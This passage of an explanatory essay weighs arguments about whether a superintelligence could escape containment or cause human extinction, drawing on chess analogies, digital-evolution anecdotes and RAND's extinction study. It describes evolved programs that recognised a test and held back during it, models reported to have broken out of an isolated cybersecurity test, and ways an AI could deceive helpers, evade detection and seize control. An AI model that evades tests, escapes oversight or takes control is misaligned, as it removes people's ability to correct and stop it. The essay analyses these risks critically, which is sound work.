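A beginner expects to lose to a chess program because such programs have beaten players like him an enormous number of times. From that record, he knows both that the program is good at finding ways to win and that there are ways to win against players like him. Nobody has a record like that for a superintelligence in a sealed room. The comparison with chess supports the claim that the machine would find a way out if there is one, but not the claim that there is one.

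Defenders of the claim can point to a broader record of skilled attackers breaking into many networks that their owners considered secure. This is the right kind of evidence, and it should worry anyone who plans to hold a superintelligence behind an ordinary corporate firewall. It is weaker evidence about a computer with no network connection, because the attackers' usual methods need one.

Chess also has fixed rules. Outside the game, the machine might bribe someone, but its operators might also switch it off. Both sides have more options without fixed rules, so we can't conclude from that alone that the machine benefits more.

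Finally, both players start with the same pieces. The effect is easy to see in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a LessWrong essay that uses ratings from a team computer game. It assumes that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. In "an otherwise even game", someone rated 14,000 among players rated 2,000 is eight such steps ahead, so the odds are 3^8 to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

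Suppose instead that the starting position alone makes the odds 10,000 to 1 against that player. The same lead in skill improves the odds of winning to 6,561 to 10,000, or a chance of about 40%. If nobody could win from that position, the starting odds are zero, and multiplying them by 6,561 leaves them at zero. The games Leela played with pieces missing are consistent with this, since skill made up for some handicaps but not others.

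Arbital accepts part of this, allowing that the usual expectation may fail in a domain so simple and closed that we already know the best play. But most disputed barriers lie between noughts and crosses and the whole world, and for those barriers the comparison with chess can't settle whether a route exists.

### Surprises from programs that can't plan

Computer scientists have often watched programs get past obstacles that looked secure. One example is the radio that an evolutionary algorithm formed inside a clock circuit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such stories from the researchers who witnessed them.

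One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it was damaged. In a simulation, their algorithm looked for the fastest way to walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk with no foot ever touching the ground, but the algorithm flipped it onto its back and had it walk on its elbows.

Another team disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected that the arm could only push a small box clumsily around the table. Instead, the algorithm found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left it holding the box firmly.

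In the third case, several barriers failed in turn. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying speed held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying during it.

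Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to do them only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. His earlier tests had judged an organism by a brief sample of its behaviour, so it could pass them and still copy faster elsewhere.

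These cases are good evidence that experts overlook routes, even in small worlds they built themselves, but weaker evidence about intelligence. Yudkowsky observes that a program can surprise us by searching where we don't look, even if it is less capable than we are overall, and he thinks most such anecdotes fit that description. Evolution could also fail a vast number of times without anyone shutting it down, which an AI trying to escape can't expect.

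We also can't tell from the collection how often barriers fail. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, and an experiment in which evolution never got past a barrier wouldn't have made a surprising story. Their advice to researchers is still sound. They recommend adopting an adversarial mindset and looking for ways an agent could exploit design decisions that seem harmless.

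Modern AI systems have done something similar on a larger scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Cases like this show that particular barriers failed, which is a strong reason to distrust similar ones. They don't show that every barrier must fail.

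### How much a failed search shows

The two sides also disagree about what to conclude when experts look for a route and find none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds a barrier and thinks there is a 60% chance that a route through it exists. It asks a team of experts to look for one, and they find nothing. If a route exists, they had a 30% chance of finding it.

Imagine 100 barriers like this one. Sixty have a route, and the team finds it in 18 of them and misses it in 42. The other 40 have no route. So the team finds no route in 82 cases, and in 42 of those a route exists. The experts' failure therefore lowers the company's estimate that this barrier has a route only from 60% to 42/82, or about 51%.

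Suppose a superintelligence behind the barrier would have a 95% chance of finding a route if one exists, including a route the experts miss, and could carry out any route it found. The probability that a route exists is 0.512, so its chance of getting through is 0.95 × 0.512, or about 49%. A perfect searcher would have a 51% chance. More intelligence could not raise that figure, because no route exists in the remaining cases.

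The defender of the practical claim is therefore right that "our experts couldn't find a way" is poor reassurance when experts miss most routes. But the critic is also right that there is a limit to what the machine's skill can achieve. That limit depends on how likely a route is to exist, and it changes a great deal under different assumptions.

| Chance of a route before the search | Chance after a team that finds 30% of routes finds none | Chance after a team that finds 90% of routes finds none |
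|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 60% | 51% | 13% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The quality of the search and the estimate people start with both matter, so two people can watch the same experts fail and still disagree completely about the danger. Someone who believes the strong claim is in the bottom row, where no failed search, however thorough, could count as evidence that a barrier works.

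The table assumes that a good enough team might find any route that exists. But some routes may depend on facts that no human knows, as Yudkowsky's air conditioner did in the eleventh century. Suppose that such routes account for half of the original 60% chance that a route exists. If a human team that would find any other kind of route finds nothing, the chance that one exists is still 30/(30 + 40), or about 43%. Adding more experts wouldn't lower that chance, because they would all lack the same facts.

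*Strong uncontainability*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives reasons for and against taking seriously routes that nobody has thought of. Every earlier generation was ignorant of important laws of nature, and it would be odd if ours were the first to know them all. But we know some subjects well enough to be confident that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive chemicals. The page also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of alien civilizations. Their absence would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, so it is weak evidence against such physics.

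The page raises the question of how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI that has no rich way to communicate. It doesn't settle whether the highest reasonable figure is more like 20% or 80%. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that when we don't know all the rules, we may be unable to put a low upper limit on an AI's chance of success. That warning is reasonable, but being unable to show that the chance is below 50% doesn't mean that it is above 50%.

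### A claim that fits any outcome

Critics can also object that no outcome could refute the claim that "it would find something you can't imagine". If someone shows that a suggested plan would fail, defenders can say the machine would have chosen a better one. If nobody can suggest a plan, they can say we should expect that when the opponent is cleverer than we are. If a real system fails to escape, they can say it wasn't intelligent enough.

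Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with alien goals. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, was published on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. They say that a theory about how AI systems learn should make testable predictions about today's systems too, and that otherwise nobody can refute it in practice. They don't demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

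They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. He might just be generous, and although one could invent many sinister motives that fit the cookies, the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. Likewise, our inability to list every route out of a room isn't specific evidence that we missed one.

S.K. argues in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, that no known AI could take over or live independently of humans, so none would gain anything by trying. On this view, the good behaviour of today's systems is little evidence of what a far stronger one would do. That is a fair point about motives, but it also means that the absence of takeover attempts can't support either side, so the case for danger needs other evidence.

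A commenter responding to the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to accepting only empirical evidence. The objection has some force, because much of the best evidence about barriers is theoretical. For example, we trust the calculation that trying every 256-bit key is infeasible, although nobody has tested them all.

It is also a mistake to treat a claim as false because it is hard to test. One escape is enough to show that there is a route through a barrier, but in a rich domain no number of failed attempts can fully confirm that there is none. So a critic who says that a barrier will hold forever is also making a claim that nobody can confirm by experiment. We should be suspicious of great confidence in any claim that is hard to test.

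The objection is strongest against claims that are true by definition. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever lets someone choose what happens despite active opposition. From this definition alone, the essay concludes that people who build something more intelligent than themselves give up control to it. But a machine that outdid every expert at science and persuasion and still failed to leave its room would not count as more intelligent in this sense. We would still have to find out whether a machine that is superhuman at cognitive tasks can get out of a room.

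Deep Blue's supporters never had this problem, because they predicted that the program would win, even though they didn't know which moves it would make, and it could have lost. Defenders of the practical claim can do the same by specifying a barrier, a starting position and a time limit, and stating how likely a given system is to get through. Suppose someone predicts that each new model has an even chance of escaping from a certain test enclosure, and ten models in a row fail. If the prediction were right and the attempts were independent, the chance of ten failures would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

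A model might hold back if it recognized the test, as Ofria's organisms did. Testers can partly address this by training models to escape and rewarding them for success. If a defender of the claim still dismisses every failure as pretence, the critic can fairly ask what result would count against it.

### Certifying a barrier and forecasting a disaster

People who argue about the burden of proof often don't notice that they are making different claims. An engineer who certifies a barrier as safe claims that no usable route exists or that the AI won't manage to use one. A single overlooked route would prove him wrong, perhaps too late to fix the barrier. He has to give positive reasons to think he has covered the routes nobody has listed, not just report that he couldn't think of any.

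Someone who forecasts disaster claims that a route exists and that the AI will find and successfully use it. She has to give positive reasons for that claim, and a lack of proof that the barrier is safe isn't enough. In the worked example, the AI has a 49% chance of getting through. That is too high for the engineer to certify the barrier, but it doesn't justify the forecaster in saying that the AI will almost certainly escape.

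The standard also depends on the decision being made. If a company will run the AI whatever happens, and the barrier lowers the chance of escape from 95% to 49%, the barrier is worth having. But if the company would run the AI only because it trusts the barrier, having the barrier exposes everyone to a 49% risk they wouldn't otherwise face.

S.K. argues that a 20% chance of genocide would be too high even if the other 80% were utopia. One can oppose such a risk without expecting disaster. A serious risk that people can't rule out would be enough to justify the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But they also predict disaster in the title of their book, and the weakness of other people's safety arguments isn't enough to support that prediction.

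A made-up example shows how demanding certification can be. Suppose an escape would do 1,000 times as much harm as a contained AI would do good. Running the AI is then worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below about one in 1,000. If the company initially puts the chance that an escape route exists at 60% and relies on experts to search for one, the experts would have to miss an existing route no more than about one time in 1,500, which no team could credibly promise.

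A simpler barrier would help more than a better search. Suppose the designers remove the network hardware, limit the output to one yes-or-no answer a day, and have good physical reasons to put the initial chance that a route exists at 1%. If a team with a 90% chance of finding such a route then finds none, the chance that one exists falls to about one in 1,000. The designers would still have to justify the 1%, which has to account for routes that depend on facts they don't know.

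## A worked case: could an AI cause human extinction?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill every human being. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the hypothesis rested on the view that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread for an AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have.

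The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction. They took three dangers that people already worry about and worked out what an AI would have to do to make each one cause human extinction. The conclusions below come from passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

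| Scenario | Main difficulty | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone, directly or indirectly | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Heating the planet with powerful greenhouse gases | Making enough of them without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

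Vermeer and his colleagues also conclude that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The team describe the heating scenario as "a potential falsification" of the hypothesis, although people often cite the study as sceptical and Vermeer's article has a sceptical tone.

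### Fixing the claim

The hypothesis specifies the goal clearly, but not where the AI starts or how long it has. A version we can check is that a superintelligence running in one company's data centres, with an internet connection, would kill every human within ten years. It starts with no control over weapons, factories or power stations, but can use any money it earns or steals. Governments and companies have weaker AI tools of their own and will try to shut it down once they notice what it is doing. The AI is willing to run a high risk of failure.

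The claim here is about a superintelligence, so arguments about current AI don't settle it. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a discussion in MIT Technology Review in which one contributor saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, given its present abilities. The contributor may well be right about that.

### Physics, prediction and missing knowledge

No law of physics protects humanity from extinction. RAND's finding on nuclear war depends on the size of the stockpile, so it isn't a hard limit. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, and the Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. Each warhead would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Qatar. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. This is good evidence about today's stockpile, but the world had about 70,000 warheads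 in the mid-1980s, and countries could build more.

His argument about nuclear winter is weaker. He points out that even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. But that comparison doesn't show how much ash people could survive, so the conclusion that some would survive rests on the team's judgement.

The heating scenario is physically possible. The gases exist, industry can make them, and they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. But our superintelligence starts without any factories, so it may not have a way to carry out the scenario.

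Prediction causes more trouble for extinction than for most goals, because almost succeeding counts as failing. By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Some would probably escape by isolating themselves. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept influenza out by closing the ports, and nobody there died of it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. (Nobody was trying to carry influenza to the islands it had missed, of course.)

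An invented example shows how much the last survivors matter. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 1,000 isolated communities, each large enough to recover but with only a 1% chance of surviving the danger that follows. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If they must survive the same danger twice, each community's chance falls to 0.01%, and the chance that all of them die out rises to about 90%.

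So an AI that could find the surviving communities and act again wouldn't have to predict which ones would survive. Otherwise, it would need more precision than anyone could count on. Heating is different because extreme heat would reach every community, so their fates wouldn't be independent and being spread out would help much less.

Missing knowledge matters most for pathogens. Vermeer's team judged that an engineered combination could probably be lethal to nearly everyone, but that is an expert guess about something nobody has observed. A superintelligence might guess better, but it would still be guessing, and a first attempt that fell short would alert everybody. For heating, scientists already understand how the gases trap heat. It is less certain whether a few thousand people could hold out in cooled shelters, and Vermeer's statement that no habitable niche would remain doesn't settle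 that.

### Factories, power stations and human helpers

The heating scenario needs a few hundred million tonnes of gas. Vermeer compares this with the plastic that people make every year, which weighs more. The comparison shows that production on this scale is possible, but also that it would be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The heating scenario needs more than 10,000 times as much gas as that extra yearly release.

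This is a good reason to expect people to notice, though not a guarantee. The illegal emissions had gone on for about five years before the report, and instruments that sample the air don't show what happens inside a factory. Because the gases last so long, noticing them late might not help.

The greatest difficulty for the claim as stated is probably the upkeep of the infrastructure AI runs on. Vermeer and his colleagues argue that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that had killed most people would lose its electricity before it could kill the rest. This is solid evidence about the present, when people repair the power lines, drive the lorries and run the chip factories.

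How long it will stay true is a matter of judgement. RAND researchers have warned that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But robots that can injure people are far easier to make than a workforce of robots that can keep mines, power stations and factories going with nobody to repair them. Someone who expects such a workforce within ten years should find the claim much more plausible than someone who doesn't.

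Human helpers could make up for some of what the AI lacks at the start. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* says the AI in the pathogen scenario would need either human assistance or generally capable robots. A superintelligence would almost certainly have the persuasive ability on RAND's list, since AI systems have already out-persuaded professional canvassers in text. But nobody has anything to gain from human extinction, so the AI would have to hide its purpose from nearly all its helpers. The helpers would also be among the people it was trying to kill, so they could help it begin but wouldn't be there later to keep the power on or search for survivors.

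Extra time helps the AI's opponents only if they can use it. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritized rapid analysis of the AI and the cyberattack, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. A government that has none of these when the power fails may waste the days when it could still act.

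### Routes that RAND didn't examine

The most obvious criticism is that the study covers only three scenarios. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization concerned with threats to human survival, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In its view, the team was trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than themselves.

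The criticism is fair, but the reply also makes the study sound more sceptical than it is. It says the team found extinction highly unlikely in all three scenarios, but the team reached no conclusion on pathogens and called heating a true threat.

A defender of the study can answer that the difficulties it describes aren't limited to those three scenarios, which is a much better argument than being unable to think of a fourth. People will be scattered over the whole planet whatever the AI tries. Any slow or visible plan gives them time to respond, and any plan with work left to do after most people are dead needs machines that can run without people.

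Still, each difficulty applies only to some routes. Distance gives little protection against a danger that reaches everyone at once, and if nobody notices a danger until it is irreversible, it is too late for a useful response. Heating the planet might have both features, and it was one of only three scenarios the team examined, so it is harder to be confident that no unlisted route has both.

Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. If such machines could copy themselves, they might reach scattered communities and need no human maintenance. But nobody has built anything like this, and developing it would presumably take many experiments. An AI that relied on these machines to overcome distance and maintenance would need knowledge that nobody has yet, and within ten years that could be just as serious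 an obstacle.

The team also acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. So we can't judge the combined danger from the three separate verdicts alone.

A longer list of scenarios would help, but it couldn't cover everything. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five classes. Four cover killing intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals, or by the AI itself. The fifth covers deaths that nobody intends. The classes are exhaustive, because either somebody intends the deaths or nobody does, but they don't tell us which methods would work.

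### Extinction as a side effect

The fifth class conflicts with the first requirement on RAND's list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that an AI could destroy humanity while pursuing some other aim, because the resources people use would also serve that aim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that a catastrophe requires no hostility or explicit intention to harm.

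Vermeer and his colleagues have a good answer to the claim as stated. An AI that starts in a data centre would have to gain control of physical systems, hide its actions for years, and keep acting after society had begun to collapse. It is hard to see how it could do all this, and kill the scattered survivors, without intending to.

The answer is weaker once the AI has power. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests for farmland, usually without wanting the animals dead. They didn't have to track down each one, because they already controlled the land. A superintelligence that covered the planet with power stations and computers might drive us extinct in the same way. It wouldn't need to aim for our extinction, but it would first need the kind of control that people have over forests.

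The RAND study supports the judgement that an AI running in one company's data centres would find it very difficult to cause human extinction within ten years, mainly because of the problems of upkeep and of killing the last survivors. It doesn't support a precise probability. We also can't multiply the odds of meeting each of the four requirements, because meeting one can help with another. An AI that persuades people very well could use them to gain control of machines.

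### When the goal is takeover, or AI already runs the economy

A takeover doesn't require the AI to kill many people. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population.

The example shows that conquerors rarely have to kill everyone. It doesn't show how an AI would become a conqueror, because the Germans who bombed Rotterdam had already invaded with a large army. Allies also helped the Dutch get their country back five years later, but people who lost control of the whole world would have no one outside to help them. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate the media and hire people with stolen money, and both are possible, but Rotterdam isn't evidence for either.

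Even so, an AI that aims for takeover instead of extinction avoids the two greatest difficulties. It doesn't have to find the last survivors, and it can keep people alive to run the power stations. RAND's study therefore offers very little reassurance about takeover, which was outside its scope.

| Claim | What the AI no longer has to do | What the verdict mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within ten years, starting in one company's data centres | Nothing | Whether machines could keep going without people |
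| Takeover within ten years, from the same start | Kill everyone, or manage without human workers | Whether it could gain enough control before people shut it down |
| Extinction within ten years, when AI already runs most factories, farms and power stations | Gain control of those systems | Whether it still needs people, and whether they can still switch it off |
| Extinction at any time after a takeover | Meet a deadline, or beat effective opponents | Whether its aims are compatible with human survival |

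Some of RAND's evidence no longer applies if AI already runs much of the economy. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, one contributor argues that extinction could come through a sudden revolt by an AI or through "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence. The contributor, who has co-written work on gradual disempowerment, thinks extinction could be more likely than not.

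An AI that people had put in charge of chemical plants wouldn't have to build factories in secret. It might not look suspicious, since everyone would expect it to make large quantities of chemicals. But an AI that "runs much of the economy" might make the decisions while people still do the repairs, in which case killing them would also shut down the AI. If robots did the repairs too, that dependence on people, which is the greatest difficulty in the original claim, would be gone.

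People would have made that change themselves, one purchase at a time, so they can also decide where to stop. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists meaningful human agency among the requirements for benefiting from AI. In practice this might mean keeping some farms, power stations and chemical plants that people can run without AI, and practising now and then to make sure they can.

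### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to change the goal halfway through the argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Someone who argues that an AI could cripple the power grid and so cause doom may have shown only that civilization could collapse, but left listeners believing that humans could go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this by treating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes.

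The Observatory's reply makes the same kind of move. It tries to show that AI could cause extinction, but argues mostly about loss of control. One reader complained that this was moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The Observatory can reasonably say that loss of control could lead to extinction, but it then has to defend both the claim that an AI would take control and the claim that people would die out as a result.

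Another mistake is to assume the AI has unlimited time. In the discussion below the reply, its defender says there is no hurry, because an AI that had taken control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That may be true after a takeover, but an AI that hasn't taken over yet might soon be replaced by its operators.

Critics of the claim more often treat a difficulty as an impossibility. RAND's team found that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, which a hurried reader may misremember as a finding that AI can't do it. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say it could. Two of the difficulties, the shortage of robots and the AI's lack of control over industry, could also shrink quickly if companies spend enough to remove them.

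Vermeer's policy argument goes further than his evidence. He says shutting down AI development makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. But the RAND study estimated neither the benefits nor the probability of extinction, and someone who cares a lot about the benefits might still want to wait for them. In the same month, MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concluded that every course it considered except an international halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm. The RAND study can't settle that disagreement, because a finding of "very difficult" doesn't tell us whether the chance of extinction is 1%, a hundred times smaller or ten times larger. Those differences matter, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people works out at 80 million deaths on average.
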